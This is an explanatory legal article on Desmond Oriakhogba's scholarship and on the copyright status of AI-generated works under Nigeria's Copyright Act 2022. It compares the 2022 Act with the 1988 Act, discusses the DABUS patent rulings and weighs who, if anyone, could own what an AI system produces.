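# Desmond Oriakhogba on copyright in AI-generated works in Nigeria

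## Oriakhogba's writings and the Nigerian copyright rules they address

Desmond Oriakhogba is a Nigerian scholar of intellectual property law. Some of his work is about whether the law can treat an artificial intelligence (AI) system as an author or inventor. In Nigeria, authorship falls under the Copyright Act 2022, which gives authors exclusive rights over their books, music, art, films and recordings for a limited period. The Act does not define artificial intelligence and has no special rule for works that a computer produces. Lawyers therefore have to apply its general provisions on originality, authorship and duration to AI output.

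An AI-generated work is output that an AI system produces without a material creative contribution from a human. If someone types "write a poem about Lagos in the rain" and publishes the result unchanged, the words, rhythm and structure come from the system. In an AI-assisted work, a person makes the creative choices and uses AI as a tool. For example, a novelist might draft a chapter, use a system to generate other versions of the dialogue, keep two lines and rewrite the rest.

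The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay draws the same line, based on United States guidance, and also uses a poem as its example. *AI and Folklore under Nigerian Law*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, treats a work as AI-assisted if its creator selects prompts or refines, edits or curates the output. That is a generous view of prompting, and no Nigerian court has yet ruled on where the line falls.

### Oriakhogba's work on AI

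Oriakhogba earned two law degrees from the University of Benin in Nigeria, in 2007 and 2014, and a doctorate from the University of Cape Town in 2019. According to a CV that the University of Venda published when he taught there, his doctoral thesis was on the regulation of collecting societies, which license copyright works for many owners. He is now an associate professor of private law at the University of the Western Cape in South Africa. According to that university's *Desmond Oriakhogba* page, he also consults for the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and tutors on its distance-learning courses.

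His journal articles on AI are about patents. A patent protects an invention and must be obtained from a patent office, unlike copyright, which protects the expression in a work and arises without an application. In 2021, Oriakhogba published two articles on DABUS, an AI system that its developer, Stephen Thaler, named as inventor in patent applications around the world. "What if DABUS came to Africa?", in the *Business Law Review*, considers inventorship and patent ownership from a Nigerian perspective. "DABUS gains territory in South Africa and Australia" builds on that article and reviews South Africa's grant of a patent to Thaler and an Australian judgment in favour of AI inventorship, which an appeal court overturned in 2022. A third article, "Situating liability for patent infringement by Artificial Intelligence Systems in South Africa" (Mukwevho and Oriakhogba, 2024), considers liability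 when an AI system infringes someone else's patent.

Oriakhogba addresses copyright in a textbook and a podcast. He wrote the textbook, first published in 2021, with Ifeoluwa Olubiyi. The second edition, Oriakhogba and Olubiyi (2023), in *Intellectual Property Law in Nigeria*, covers the whole field and examines what AI means for it. Emerole (2023), in *Book Review*, describes a chapter on digitization that covers both authorship and inventorship: the place of machine-made art in intellectual property law, whether a machine can be an inventor, and whether an algorithm can be independent of its creator. Emerole, who leads the intellectual property department of a Lagos law firm, reports these questions but not the book's answers. He does record Oriakhogba and Olubiyi's shared position that Nigerian copyright law must keep pace with technology and that lawmakers should ensure that it does.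 That position is too broad to settle who, if anyone, is the author of an AI-generated work.

The podcast episode "AI and copyright" is part of the Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law's *SAIL Series*, but its description is mostly about patents. It lists ownership of AI inventions, the DABUS case, and the situation in China, Australia and South Africa, followed by a look at the Nigerian copyright act. The listing gives no date, so it is unclear whether Oriakhogba was discussing the present Act or its predecessor.

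Ncube, Oriakhogba and two colleagues edited *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa* (2023), which has sixteen chapters on subjects from labour law to mining. The four editors wrote the first chapter, on the challenges and opportunities of AI for Africa, and the last, on policy and legal recommendations. The contents list from the publisher, LexisNexis, has one chapter with intellectual property in its title, by Chijioke Okorie, and none on copyright in AI output.

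Panashe C. Zowa, not Oriakhogba, wrote the chapter "AI-Generated Works and African Copyright Law" in Routledge's *Intellectual Property Rights and Sustainable Development Goals in Africa*, which Afronomicslaw's *Book Review II* (2026) dates to 2025. Oriakhogba co-edited the book and co-wrote its introduction and a chapter on patents and public health in South Africa, so Zowa's proposals are not evidence of what Oriakhogba thinks.

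No known article by Oriakhogba deals solely with copyright in AI output, and the book titles in the University of the Western Cape's *Publications 2024* and its lists for the two preceding years include none on the subject. His *Authorship, Ownership and Enforcement of Copyright* (2015) deals with the Nigerian position on copyright. He has since written books on collective management and on the right to research, and co-written an article on the control of copyright after an author's death. But his sustained published argument about AI concerns patents, which have their own statute and tests, so applying it to copyright is an inference.

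### Eligibility, authorship and duration in the 2022 Act

The National Assembly passed the Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Copyright Act, 2022* (2023) in 2022, and President Muhammadu Buhari signed it on 17 March 2023. Section 2 lists six kinds of eligible work: literary works, musical works, artistic works, audiovisual works, sound recordings and broadcasts. Computer programs count as literary works, so the code of an AI system can be protected by copyright whether or not the text or pictures the system produces are.

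Literary, musical and artistic works must meet two further conditions. The first is originality, which requires that "some effort" went into making the work to give it an original character. The provision does not specify who must make the effort. The second is fixation, which requires that the work exist in a medium from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate it, directly or with a machine. The medium may be one "known or later to be developed", so a poem in a file on a server should meet this condition. Section 2 does not apply either condition to audiovisual works, sound recordings or broadcasts, so a recording of a song can qualify for copyright even if the song does not.

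The Act sets few other requirements. A literary, musical or artistic work can qualify for copyright regardless of its quality or purpose. Copyright begins when the work is created, without registration or any other formality. A work can still qualify even if making it infringed the copyright in another work. However, section 3 excludes ideas, procedures, concepts and mere data, among other things.

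An eligible work also needs a link to Nigeria or to a country with which Nigeria shares a treaty obligation. Under section 5, the author, or one of several joint authors, must be a Nigerian citizen, an individual who habitually resides in Nigeria, or a company incorporated under Nigerian law when making the work or a substantial part of it. An AI system is none of these, but a work can also qualify under other sections. Section 6 confers copyright on a literary, musical, artistic or audiovisual work first published in Nigeria, and on a sound recording made there, regardless of the author's nationality. Section 7 covers works made under the direction or control of a government or a prescribed international body, and section 8 extends protection by treaty, based on either the author or the place of first publication.

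The lack of a qualified author under section 5 therefore does not, on its own, rule out copyright in AI output. Other parts of the Act pose a more serious obstacle because they presuppose an author of some kind. Section 28, for example, vests copyright initially in the author, subject to agreement and certain exceptions.

Section 108 identifies the author separately for different kinds of work:

- For an audiovisual work, it is the person who made the arrangements for the making of the work, unless the parties agree otherwise by contract.
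- For a sound recording, it is the person who made the arrangements for the recording.
- For a broadcast, it is the person who arranged its making or its transmission from within the country.
- For a photograph, it is the person who took it.
- For a collective work, such as an anthology, it is the person responsible for selecting and arranging the contents.

The Act's list of authors has no entry for an ordinary novel, poem, song or painting, the kinds of work people most often ask AI systems to produce. Mondaq's *Transitioning from Pen to Protection* also notes that the Act has no general definition of "author" and instead identifies authors by category.

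Another difficulty is how long copyright would last if an AI system were treated as the author. Under section 19, copyright in a literary, musical or artistic work other than a photograph lasts until 70 years after the end of the year in which the author dies. For joint authors, the last death counts. An AI system does not die, so the formula would give no end date for its works.

Other terms do not depend on when the author died. Audiovisual works and photographs are protected for 50 years from the end of the year in which they first became available to the public with the author's consent, or for 50 years from creation if nobody released them within that time. Sound recordings follow the same pattern, and broadcasts are protected for 50 years from the first transmission. Anonymous and pseudonymous literary, musical and artistic works are protected for 70 years from release or creation,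 but the ordinary term applies once the author becomes known. This rule is meant for works whose author is hidden, so it fits poorly with machine-made text that has no author.

Moral rights are an author's personal rights, as distinct from the economic rights to copy and sell. Section 14 lets an author claim authorship of the work and object to distortions that would harm "his honour or reputation". The author cannot transfer these rights while alive. They pass by will or by operation of law on death, and they last as long as the copyright. The section also lets a person object when someone falsely attributes a work to him. The objector need not have written anything, so this right could help a poet whose name someone attaches to machine-generated verses.

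### What changed from the 1988 Act

Oriakhogba's writings on Nigerian copyright from before March 2023, including the 2015 article and the first edition of the textbook, address an older statute. The statute began as Decree No. 47 of 1988, and WIPO publishes the text with amendments up to 1999. A 2004 compilation of federal laws renumbered some provisions, but the section numbers in the table follow the 1999 text. Emerole notes that the second edition of the textbook discusses the new Act.

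| Point | 1988 Act, as amended to 1999 | 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | "sufficient effort" (s. 1) | "some effort" (s. 2) |
| Fixation | "any definite medium of expression" (s. 1) | "any medium of expression" (s. 2) |
| Individuals who qualify as authors | Citizens of Nigeria and people domiciled there (s. 2) | Citizens of Nigeria and people habitually resident there (s. 5) |
| Author of a literary, musical or artistic work | "the creator of the work" (s. 39), with a separate rule for photographs | No general definition; separate rules for photographs and collective works (s. 108) |
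| Author of a sound recording | The person who arranged it or, for music, the artist in whose name it was made, subject to contract (s. 39) | The person who arranged it (s. 108) |
| Term for literary, musical and artistic works, except photographs | Author's life plus 70 years; 70 years from first publication for a government or company (First Schedule) | Author's life plus 70 years; 50 years for government works; no separate term for companies (s. 19) |
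| Moral rights | Perpetual and inalienable (s. 11) | Last as long as the copyright and pass only on death (s. 14) |

The differences also affect older works, because section 107 applies the 2022 Act to works made before it commenced in the same way as to later ones. A court deciding today whether copyright subsists in a text that an AI system produced in 2021 would start from the present wording, even though commentary from that year discussed the old wording.

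The change from "sufficient" to "some" effort appears to reduce the effort required for copyright. Mondaq's *A Review of the Nigerian Copyright Act 2022* takes it to mean that any level of effort may now be enough, which could spare courts from deciding how much work an author did. That is a reasonable reading of "some", but both Acts also require the effort to give the work an original character, so a claimant who shows only that he spent time at a keyboard may still fail.

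The 2022 Act also drops a useful provision on companies. Both it and the 1988 Act allow a company to be an author, but a company, like a computer, has no death from which to count the copyright term. The 1988 Act therefore counted a company's 70 years from first publication. Section 19 of the 2022 Act has no equivalent for literary, musical and artistic works, so a company claiming to be the author of AI-generated text would have trouble showing when its copyright ends.

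The most important change for AI output is probably the removal of the general definition of "author". Under the 1988 Act, a claimant to a poem or a painting had to be its "creator". Practitioners still use the word in that sense. *Transitioning from Pen to Protection* describes an author as the creator of an original work in tangible form, then notes that the current Act has no general definition. The omission may therefore make little practical difference, and nothing in the Act suggests that legislators removed the definition with AI in mind. The old wording also did not expressly require the creator to be human. A Nigerian court would now have to interpret "author" from ordinary usage and the surrounding provisions, including those that protect an author's reputation and refer to the author's date of death.

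## Whether AI output can be original and have an author under Nigerian law

Most Nigerian lawyers who have written about AI-generated works think the works have no copyright, because the author is meant to be a person under the Copyright Act. They disagree about whether the works also fail the originality test. The Act's separate rules for films and sound recordings may protect some output that would not be protected as text or pictures.

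### Oriakhogba on originality and authorship

Oriakhogba's most detailed known statement on originality is in *Development, Concept and Scope of Copyright Protection in Nigeria* (Oriakhogba and Fenemigho, 2014), an article about the 1988 Act that does not discuss AI. Oriakhogba and Fenemigho observe that the Act required "sufficient effort" but did not define how much was sufficient. They found few Nigerian cases on the point, so they also relied on foreign ones.

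In *Offrey v Ola* (1969), a Nigerian court refused copyright in a school record book of mainly ruled lines because the plaintiff had not shown that he put substantial labour into it. In *Yemitan v Daily Times*, reported in 1980, the court treated work, labour or taste as essential to originality. In the English case *University of London Press v University Tutorial Press* (1916), which concerned mathematics examination papers, the judge held that a work must originate from the author and not be copied, but need not express a new idea or take long to write. Oriakhogba and Fenemigho concluded that there is no objective measure of the skill and labour required, so courts decide case by case. In their view, a copied work cannot have copyright however much skill went into it.

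In these cases, the courts considered both how much labour went into a work and where the work came from. With AI, these two considerations can lead to different conclusions. A system may do a great deal of processing to produce a picture that copies no earlier picture, yet the picture may not originate from anyone the law would call an author.

*Monkey Selfie and Authorship in Copyright Law* (Ncube and Oriakhogba, 2018) considers a photograph taken by a monkey from the perspectives of Nigerian and South African law. The photographer David Slater had set up his equipment in Indonesia when the monkey pressed the shutter. An animal rights group sued him for infringement on the monkey's behalf in *Naruto v Slater*, but the American courts dismissed the claim because the American copyright statute does not let an animal sue. The second edition of Oriakhogba and Olubiyi's textbook has a heading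 for the case in its chapter on authorship and ownership.

The comparison with AI is useful because in both cases no human made the picture in the usual way, but it is limited. The American ruling was about who could sue, and the 2018 article concerns an animal and was written under the 1988 Act. Neither can be taken as Oriakhogba's view on AI output under the present law.

*Lessons for Nigeria* (Adaka and Olubiyi, 2022) cites the textbook's first edition for a definition of AI, the idea that a copyright work expresses its author's personality, and the statement that copyright mainly aims to encourage creativity. The personality idea would favour a human author, but it is a possible justification for copyright, not a test in the Nigerian statute. In the preface to the second edition, Oriakhogba and Olubiyi write that Nigeria can draw on foreign judicial and administrative decisions about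 AI. The Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law's description of Oriakhogba's podcast contains no opinion on originality or authorship. The citations, preface and podcast description do not show whether Oriakhogba thinks AI output can be original.

### The argument against protection

The usual case against copyright in AI-generated text, music and pictures has four premises and a conclusion:

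1. A work needs effort that gives it an original character.
2. The effort must be the author's.
3. An author must be a person.
4. An AI system is not a person.
5. Therefore, output to which no human contributed has no copyright.

People disagree about whether AI output can meet the effort requirement in section 2 of the Act. An article in the Nigerian Tribune argues that it cannot, because a model assembles its output from existing human work. This argument goes too far, because human authors also build on earlier work, and the judge in the examination-paper case said that drawing on a common stock of knowledge did not rule out copyright. The Act also allows copyright in a work even if making it infringed someone else's copyright. The objection is much stronger when a system reproduces a particular text or picture, since the result is then a copy.

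Adaka and Olubiyi reached the opposite conclusion on originality under the 1988 Act, reasoning that a machine can spend time, energy and effort on a work without copying, so its output could satisfy the Nigerian test. They also saw no difficulty with fixation. They contrasted the Nigerian originality test with that of civil-law countries, where a work must bear the mark of its author's personality, and doubted that current AI had a personality to express. Their reading is a little easier to defend under the 2022 Act, which requires "some effort" where the 1988 Act required "sufficient effort".

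Section 2 does not say whose effort counts. BusinessDay paraphrases it as requiring effort from "the creator", but the clause does not contain that word. The case law that Oriakhogba and Fenemigho discuss is better support for this reading, because it requires the work to originate from the author. If a Nigerian court followed that approach, a work without an author could not be original, and AI output would fail the tests of both originality and authorship. Adaka and Olubiyi would then be wrong about originality but right about the result. However, the English judge in 1916 was distinguishing authors from copyists and had no reason to consider machines. A court that kept to the words of section 2 could still accept a machine's effort.

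The premise that an author must be a person has more support in the Act, though some writers overstate that support. Itanyi, in *Reconceptualizing the Protection of AI-Generated Works in the Digital Age* (2024), writes that section 108 defines an author as any person who creates one of the listed kinds of work. Maduka, Oyundoyin and Adejumo, in *Authorship, Ownership, and Ethical Issues in AI-generated Research* (2025), cite the writer of a literary work and the composer of a musical work as examples from that section, but it does not define the author of either kind of work. Its other definitions refer to a person, and it would be odd if only literary and musical works could have an author who is not a person. Section 5 lists only individuals and companies, and the rules on death and reputation also suggest that an author must be a person.

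They do not show that every author must be human. Itanyi relies on section 5, which includes companies, but concludes that AI-generated content has no protection because its creator is not human. That reason would also exclude companies, so it is more accurate to say that the creator is not a legal person.

Adaka and Olubiyi report that scholars disagree about whether an author must be human. Owen Dean, who writes on South African copyright, thinks that only natural persons can be authors of literary, musical and artistic works. Jane Ginsburg, an American copyright scholar, sees the author as a human creator, and Adaka and Olubiyi take this to mean that treating a company as an author confuses authorship with ownership. John Asein thinks the author is whoever created the work or made its production possible, and need not be human. Asein was Director-General of the Nigerian Copyright Commission,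 the government body that administers copyright, when he wrote the foreword to the first edition of Oriakhogba and Olubiyi's textbook, but his view of authorship comes from his own 2012 book and is not the Commission's guidance.

The distinction between a human and a legal person matters because a company that runs an AI system could claim to be the author of the system's output. A company can exert effort only through someone or something else. The law has familiar ways of treating employees' acts as the company's, but Nigeria has no equivalent rule for a machine, because the Act has no provision for computer-generated works. Such a provision would treat the person who made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author.

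None of these writers suggests that an AI system already has legal personality in Nigeria. Maduka and colleagues point out that Nigerian courts treat companies, trade unions and partnerships as legal persons, and that the law creates legal personality. Legislators could therefore extend it to AI, but have not. Adaka and Olubiyi cite *Microsoft v Franike* (2012) to show why an author's status matters. The Court of Appeal held that a claimant could not sue for infringement without sufficient proof that it was a qualified author. Olubiyi has criticized the decision elsewhere.

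The argument is therefore fairly strong for a poem, tune or picture to which no person made a creative contribution, though it is stronger on authorship than on originality. Adaka and Olubiyi reach this conclusion under the 1988 Act, and little in the 2022 Act changes it.

The conclusion does not extend to AI-assisted works. Itanyi accepts that a work can have copyright if a human was involved, and Maduka and colleagues think that prompting or creative direction may be enough to make someone an author. Both leave open how much involvement the law requires. Under Ginsburg's approach, the greater the machine's role, the more the person must show that their own role determined the work's form and content.

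### Films and sound recordings

The argument is much weaker for films and sound recordings. These do not need to be original, and their author is the person who made the arrangements for them. A person could be the author without writing the script, performing the music or operating a camera.

BusinessDay sees this as a possible way to extend copyright to AI output. It gives the example of Synthesia, a service that turns a script into a video of a realistic avatar speaking the words. The user, who supplies the script and chooses the avatar, has arguably arranged for the making of an audiovisual work, although there was no cast or crew.

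Whether these steps are enough is less certain. According to BusinessDay, the person who makes the arrangements is usually the director, who edits scripts, directs actors and oversees the finished film. Adaka and Olubiyi instead connect film authorship with producers, who provide money, resources and a platform. If "arrangements" means creative direction, a user who spends an hour choosing scenes has a better claim than one who types a sentence. If it means funding and resources, the company that runs the AI service might also claim to be the author. BusinessDay considers the position of generative AI in film and music uncertain and advises people who need to own their work to use AI only as an aid.

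A literal reading of the Act could lead to the strange result that an AI-generated video has copyright when a still picture made from the same prompt does not. Suppose someone types "a fishing boat leaving Lagos at dawn" into two systems, and one returns a picture and the other a ten-second video. Only the picture, as an artistic work, needs effort that gives it an original character. For the video, the user can argue that typing the prompt was enough to arrange for its making.

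The same may be true of music. A person who arranges for an AI system to produce a recording may be the author of that recording, but the tune and lyrics are separate musical and literary works. Another singer might then not infringe any copyright by performing and re-recording the song, but copying the original audio file could infringe the copyright in the recording. A court could avoid these results by requiring substantial human arrangements, but section 108 does not specify how substantial they must be.

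A collective work raises a similar issue. An editor who chooses forty poems from a thousand that an AI system produced and arranges them may be the author of the anthology, but that does not make the editor the author of any of the poems.

### Guidance from courts and officials

Nigerian courts and officials have done little to settle these questions. At the end of 2024, Itanyi found no court decision or official statement on AI-generated works. Maduka and colleagues still found no Nigerian judgment in 2025. A May 2026 analysis by the law firm Olisa Agbakoba Legal, *The AMVCAs And The Evolving Legal Questions Around Creative Ownership In Africa*, discusses AI-assisted design but cites no Nigerian ruling or Copyright Commission guidance on AI.

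Government policy has not filled the gap. BusinessDay reports that the National Intellectual Property Policy and Strategy of August 2022 does not mention emerging technologies. According to Maduka and colleagues, a national AI strategy from August 2024 sets out principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability but does not directly address the use of AI in universities and research. Adaka and Olubiyi had suggested that the Commission adopt a policy while the country waited for new legislation.

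### Three cases

#### An image from a one-line prompt

Suppose someone types "a market in Kano at sunset, in the style of an oil painting" and publishes the first picture that appears. Typing the prompt takes some effort, but copyright requires effort that gives the picture its original character. The user chose the subject, the time of day and a general style, while the system determined the faces, the stalls, the composition and the brushwork. Section 3 of the Act excludes ideas and concepts from copyright, and the prompt supplies little more than those, so the picture probably has no copyright.

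The user could cite a Chinese case that Maduka and colleagues discuss, *Li Yunkai v Liu Yuanchun* (2023). The plaintiff had used prompts to make an image, and the defendant used it in an online article without the plaintiff's watermark. The Beijing Internet Court found the image original because the plaintiff had made aesthetic choices and put in intellectual effort from conception to final selection. Maduka and colleagues think Nigerian courts could adopt the same reasoning, though the decision does not bind them.

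A user who accepted an AI tool's first result might not qualify as the author of an original work. The claim would be stronger if the user tested several versions, changed the composition and lighting, and chose the one that matched a particular plan. Mondaq's *AI and Folklore under Nigerian Law* would accept the selection of prompts as a human contribution, but the Act also requires that a deliberate choice affect the character of the finished work.

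#### A text that its user rewrites heavily

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system for a 1,500-word essay, then changes its structure, replaces most of the sentences and adds examples from her own fieldwork. Her effort on the expression of the work gives the final version its character, and she is a person whom the law can recognize as an author. Maduka and colleagues would treat a researcher who makes a substantial contribution as an author even if she used generative AI, and nothing in the Act suggests otherwise.

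Her copyright may not protect every sentence equally. Suppose another writer copies only two paragraphs, which she had left exactly as the system wrote them. Infringement involves copying all or a substantial part of a protected work, and the other writer could argue that these paragraphs did not originate from her. Her case would be stronger if the writer copied her examples, her revised argument or her detailed organization of the essay.

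Proof could be difficult if she kept only the final file. Earlier drafts and a record of the prompts would show what she changed. Itanyi also notes that voluntary registration can provide useful evidence in an infringement case, but registration would not make her the author of the system's sentences.

#### The 2026 gown dispute

A dispute over a cathedral-inspired gown arose from the Africa Magic Viewers' Choice Awards, held in Lagos in May 2026. According to Olisa Agbakoba Legal's account of the public statements, Nana Akua Addo approached the fashion house Almée Couture with a concept. Their commercial relationship broke down, Almée reportedly refunded the money, and another designer made the finished gown. Almée said it still owned its sketches and its interpretation of the concept. Addo disputed Almée's allegations and published screenshots meant to show that the creative direction and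 AI-generated mood boards came from her.

The dispute involves an AI concept image, Almée's digital illustration and the gown. Addo's screenshots may help show where the idea for the concept image came from, but copyright does not protect ideas. To claim the image as her work, she would need evidence that she shaped its visible details through prompts, selection or editing. If she did not, the image may have no author.

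A human clearly contributed to Almée's illustration, but the firm asks whether the illustration sufficiently transformed the AI image. If it substantially reproduces that image, Almée's claim is weaker. This fits Oriakhogba and Fenemigho's view that skill cannot earn copyright for a copy. The firm's standard may still be too demanding, because it relies on *Feist*, an American decision that requires a minimum of creativity, whereas the Nigerian Act requires some effort that gives the work an original character. If Almée redesigned the bodice or worked out new ornament, it could claim copyright in those additions without transforming the whole image.

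Whether the gown infringed Almée's rights depends on what the other designer copied. Copying a cathedral-inspired shape that was already in the AI image would not help Almée's case much, even if the shape was in the illustration too. Copying details that Almée added would be better evidence. The refund did not by itself transfer any copyright in the illustration to Addo, because section 30(3) of the Act requires an assignment to be in writing.

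## Who should own what an AI system produces

In copyright law, the author of a work is the person the law treats as its maker, and the owner is the person who holds the exclusive rights in it. They can be different people. A novelist who sells her copyright to a publisher is still the author, but the publisher decides who may print the book. Nigerian law normally gives a new copyright to the author first, so if a text has no author, it is hard to say who its first owner would be.

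### First ownership under the 2022 Act

Under section 28 of Nigeria's Copyright Act, the author is the first owner of the copyright in a work unless an agreement provides otherwise. The main exception is for the public sector. When someone creates a work as an employee of a government body, or for that body under a contract for services, the body owns the copyright unless the parties agree otherwise. The same rule covers certain international organizations.

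Private employers have no such rule in their favour. A copywriter at a Lagos advertising agency is the first owner of the copyright in the brochures she writes, unless an agreement gives it to the agency. The same applies if she uses AI as a tool and makes the creative choices herself.

A person who commissions a portrait, photograph or film for private and domestic purposes does not become the owner either, but section 28 gives them a licence for non-commercial use and a right to stop the work from being shown or distributed to the public. Section 29 gives the copyright in a collective work to the person who initiated or directed it, so the publisher of an anthology might own the copyright in the collection even though its editor is the author.

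Section 28's reference to agreements matters for AI services because their terms often specify who owns the output. An agreement can decide which party holds a copyright, but it cannot create one, because the section covers only copyright "conferred by this Act". If a picture has no author, a term that gives the user all rights in it may transfer nothing. The term could still bind the AI company, but not a stranger who copied the picture. Under section 30, an author can assign the copyright in a future work, but not the rights in all future works.

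### Oriakhogba on DABUS and patent ownership

Oriakhogba's fullest known reasoning on AI and ownership concerns the DABUS patent applications. Thaler said that DABUS had devised two inventions on its own, a food container based on fractal geometry and a flashing light for emergencies. He named DABUS as the inventor and claimed the patents himself as its owner, so he had to show that DABUS could be an inventor and that he had a right to its inventions.

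Oriakhogba's first article on the case, "What if DABUS came to Africa?", is about Nigerian law. Thaler had applied through the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor seek patents in many countries with one international application. Adaka and Olubiyi point out that Nigeria is a party to the treaty, so a similar application could reach the Nigerian registry.

Nigeria's Patents and Designs Act of 1970 distinguishes the "statutory inventor" from the "true inventor". The statutory inventor is the first person to file for a patent or to claim priority from a foreign application, and has the right to the patent even if someone else devised the invention. The true inventor is the one who devised it, and has a right to be named in the patent that no contract can remove. A company can be a statutory inventor, but Adaka and Olubiyi think a true inventor must be human. Mondaq's *Patenting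 artificial intelligence AI innovations in Nigeria* notes that even the provision on statutory inventors uses the words "person" and "he".

Adaka and Olubiyi cite Oriakhogba's article to support an argument about legal personality. If DABUS were the true inventor and someone else obtained a patent without naming it, DABUS could not object or sue as a human inventor could. It is not a legal person and has no standing to bring a case, so its right to be named would be worthless.

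Thaler compared DABUS to a child who acts through a legal representative. The comparison does not help him much, because a child is already a legal person and the representative only exercises the child's rights. The European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal rejected his applications in December 2021. It reasoned that humans have legal personality because they are human, and other legal persons have it through a legal fiction. No law had created such a fiction for AI, so DABUS could not hold rights or pass them on.

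Oriakhogba's second article, "DABUS gains territory in South Africa and Australia", examines the two countries where Thaler had initially succeeded. South Africa's patent office granted him a patent in July 2021. Under South African law, an applicant must be the inventor or someone who has acquired the right to apply "from him", and the latter must provide an assignment or other proof that satisfies the registrar. According to the law firm Webber Wentzel's *Patenting AI inventions*, Thaler received the patent as DABUS's successor in title because he owned DABUS. An article in TechSmart says the patent office had no proof of an assignment on file.

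The grant is weak evidence that South African law accepts AI inventors, because the patent office does not examine the substance of an application. Chambers and Partners' *Patent Litigation 2026* (2026) confirms that this is still the case. The office grants a patent if the application meets the formal requirements, and leaves questions such as novelty and inventiveness to the courts if a dispute arises.

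In 2021, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia ruled for Thaler. He held that the patent office had confused who can own a patent with who can be an inventor. In his view, a machine could be an inventor, and its owner could be entitled to the invention. Naming the machine would also avoid arguments over whether the inventor was its programmer, owner, operator or trainer, or the person who supplied the data.

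Oriakhogba thought both decisions were wrong. As Adaka and Olubiyi report his argument, neither country's decision-makers had properly analysed the relevant provisions. Mukwevho and Oriakhogba later cited the article as an example of two criticisms of the South African grant. One is that naming an AI inventor conflicts with the human-centred foundations of South African patent law. The other is that purposive interpretation, which means reading a statute in light of its aims, does not allow a court or office to depart from the statute's express provisions. This was a reply to supporters of the grant, who had relied on purposive interpretation.

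Oriakhogba also argued that patent law must balance the patent owner's interests against those of users and society. Justice Beach had emphasized the incentive to develop and use inventive machines, which mainly concerns the owner's side of that balance. In *Generative AI and South Africa's intellectual property law* (2025), Mupangavanhu, who also teaches at the University of the Western Cape, describes human inventorship as one of the checks that keep creators' rights in balance with users' rights. If machines could produce inventions cheaply and in large numbers, removing that check might let the machines' owners obtain many more monopolies.

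These are objections to recognizing AI inventors under existing law. In the paper's abstract, Oriakhogba asks whether recognizing them "without reform" would undermine intellectual property protection's focus on human creation and agency. That wording leaves open whether legislators should change the law.

Later rulings supported his conclusion. In 2022, the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia reversed Justice Beach's decision. In 2023, the UK Supreme Court held that DABUS could not be an inventor under British patent law and that owning the machine did not entitle Thaler to a patent. Mupangavanhu writes that the general answer from courts and patent offices has been "a resounding no". South Africa remains the exception. Mukwevho and Oriakhogba write that Thaler's patent there is valid until a court sets it aside, and that the patent office could rely on it when considering future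 applications.

### Applying the patent arguments to copyright

This paragraph draws an inference from these arguments and does not report Oriakhogba's stated view on copyright. The argument about legal personality applies best to copyright. Under section 30 of the Copyright Act, copyright is movable property that passes by assignment, by will or by operation of law. An AI system cannot own property, make a will or sign an assignment. If the law treated the system as an author, section 28 would give the copyright to something that could not hold it, sell it or sue over it.

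The system's owner would then need some other basis for claiming the copyright, and owning the machine is unlikely to be enough. Under section 30, owning the material that embodies a work does not by itself give a person the copyright. The provision is about objects such as canvases and manuscripts, but the same principle would count against a claim based only on owning a computer.

The argument about balance applies partly to copyright. Section 1 of the Act lists the protection of authors' "intellectual efforts" among its objectives, along with access to creative works. Copyright is narrower than a patent because it only stops copying, while a patent can also stop someone who later devises the same invention independently. But copyright lasts longer. A Nigerian patent lasts 20 years, and copyright in a novel lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

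Other parts of the patent debate have no real equivalent in copyright. Copyright arises without an application, so no Nigerian official could grant it to an AI system's owner after checking a form. The Federal High Court would probably be the first to consider the owner's claim, in an infringement case. Copyright also does not require an inventive step, the patent law test that an invention must not be obvious to a person skilled in the field. Mupangavanhu thinks this test is difficult to apply to AI and cites Oriakhogba on the point.

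In one respect, AI output may be harder to own under copyright than under patent law. The Patents and Designs Act gives the right to a patent to the first person to file, even if that person is not the true inventor. The Copyright Act has no similar rule for assigning ownership when a work has no author.

### The possible owners

In *Authorship and AI Generated Work*, an article in the Nigerian Bar Journal, Olowononi and Eletta argue that AI-generated works are original and should have copyright. They find problems with all the usual candidates for owning that copyright.

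They reject ownership by the AI system because it is not conscious, does not respond to financial rewards and cannot understand moral rights. Consciousness cannot be essential, since companies own copyright without it. The point about rewards is stronger, because if a system would produce the same picture without copyright, giving it the copyright achieves nothing. Thaler's best argument for naming AI in patents was that it would inform the public and discourage people from taking credit for a machine's work. But the law could require people to disclose their use of AI without giving the AI any rights.

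The developer has a better claim to a reward because it built the system. Olowononi and Eletta reply that a teacher does not own a pupil's work, and that a large system has many programmers, none of whom determined a particular output. The developer can also own the copyright in the system's code. In a case in Shenzhen, China, that Olowononi and Eletta discuss, a company had copied a financial article that the technology company Tencent generated with its Dreamwriter program. The court protected the article and, they say, credited the program's creator. But Tencent was also using the program to publish news, so the case does not show that a developer should prevail over a separate user.

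The argument for giving copyright to the system's owner compares AI to an employee. In the United States, an employer owns a "work made for hire", so a company might own what its machine produces. This comparison is less persuasive in Nigeria, where section 28 does not give private employers the copyright in their employees' work. Olowononi and Eletta also fear that wealthy companies would monopolize creative production and replace artists with cheap AI systems.

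A user can argue that AI is a tool, like a paintbrush. The user asked for the output and may be the only person who knows it exists. Olowononi and Eletta object that a paintbrush cannot produce anything on its own, and that a user might be rewarded for a work that took no intellectual effort. If the user made the creative choices, the result is an AI-assisted work and the user can already claim to be its author. A special rule for users would therefore mainly benefit people who contributed very little.

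The remaining option is that nobody owns the output and anyone may use it. This would give human creators more material to work with. Olowononi and Eletta think it would discourage investment in AI, but they offer no evidence, and AI companies can charge for access to their systems whether or not the output has copyright. They conclude that AI output should be protected, but they also warn that treating machine creativity as equal to human creativity could stifle people's creativity in the long term, which is a reason to leave AI output unprotected.

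The present Act also most likely leaves text and pictures with no human creative contribution unowned. Supporters of a new right should have to show that useful works would not be made without it, and neither Olowononi and Eletta nor Adaka and Olubiyi show this.

### Proposals for new legislation

Adaka and Olubiyi want legislators to protect computer-generated works and to treat the owner or operator of the AI system as the author. They define the owner as the person who acquired the machine from its creator, and the operator as the person who controlled it when it made the work. They prefer this to giving AI general legal personality, which they think would take many years to develop. They would treat the human as the author of AI-assisted works.

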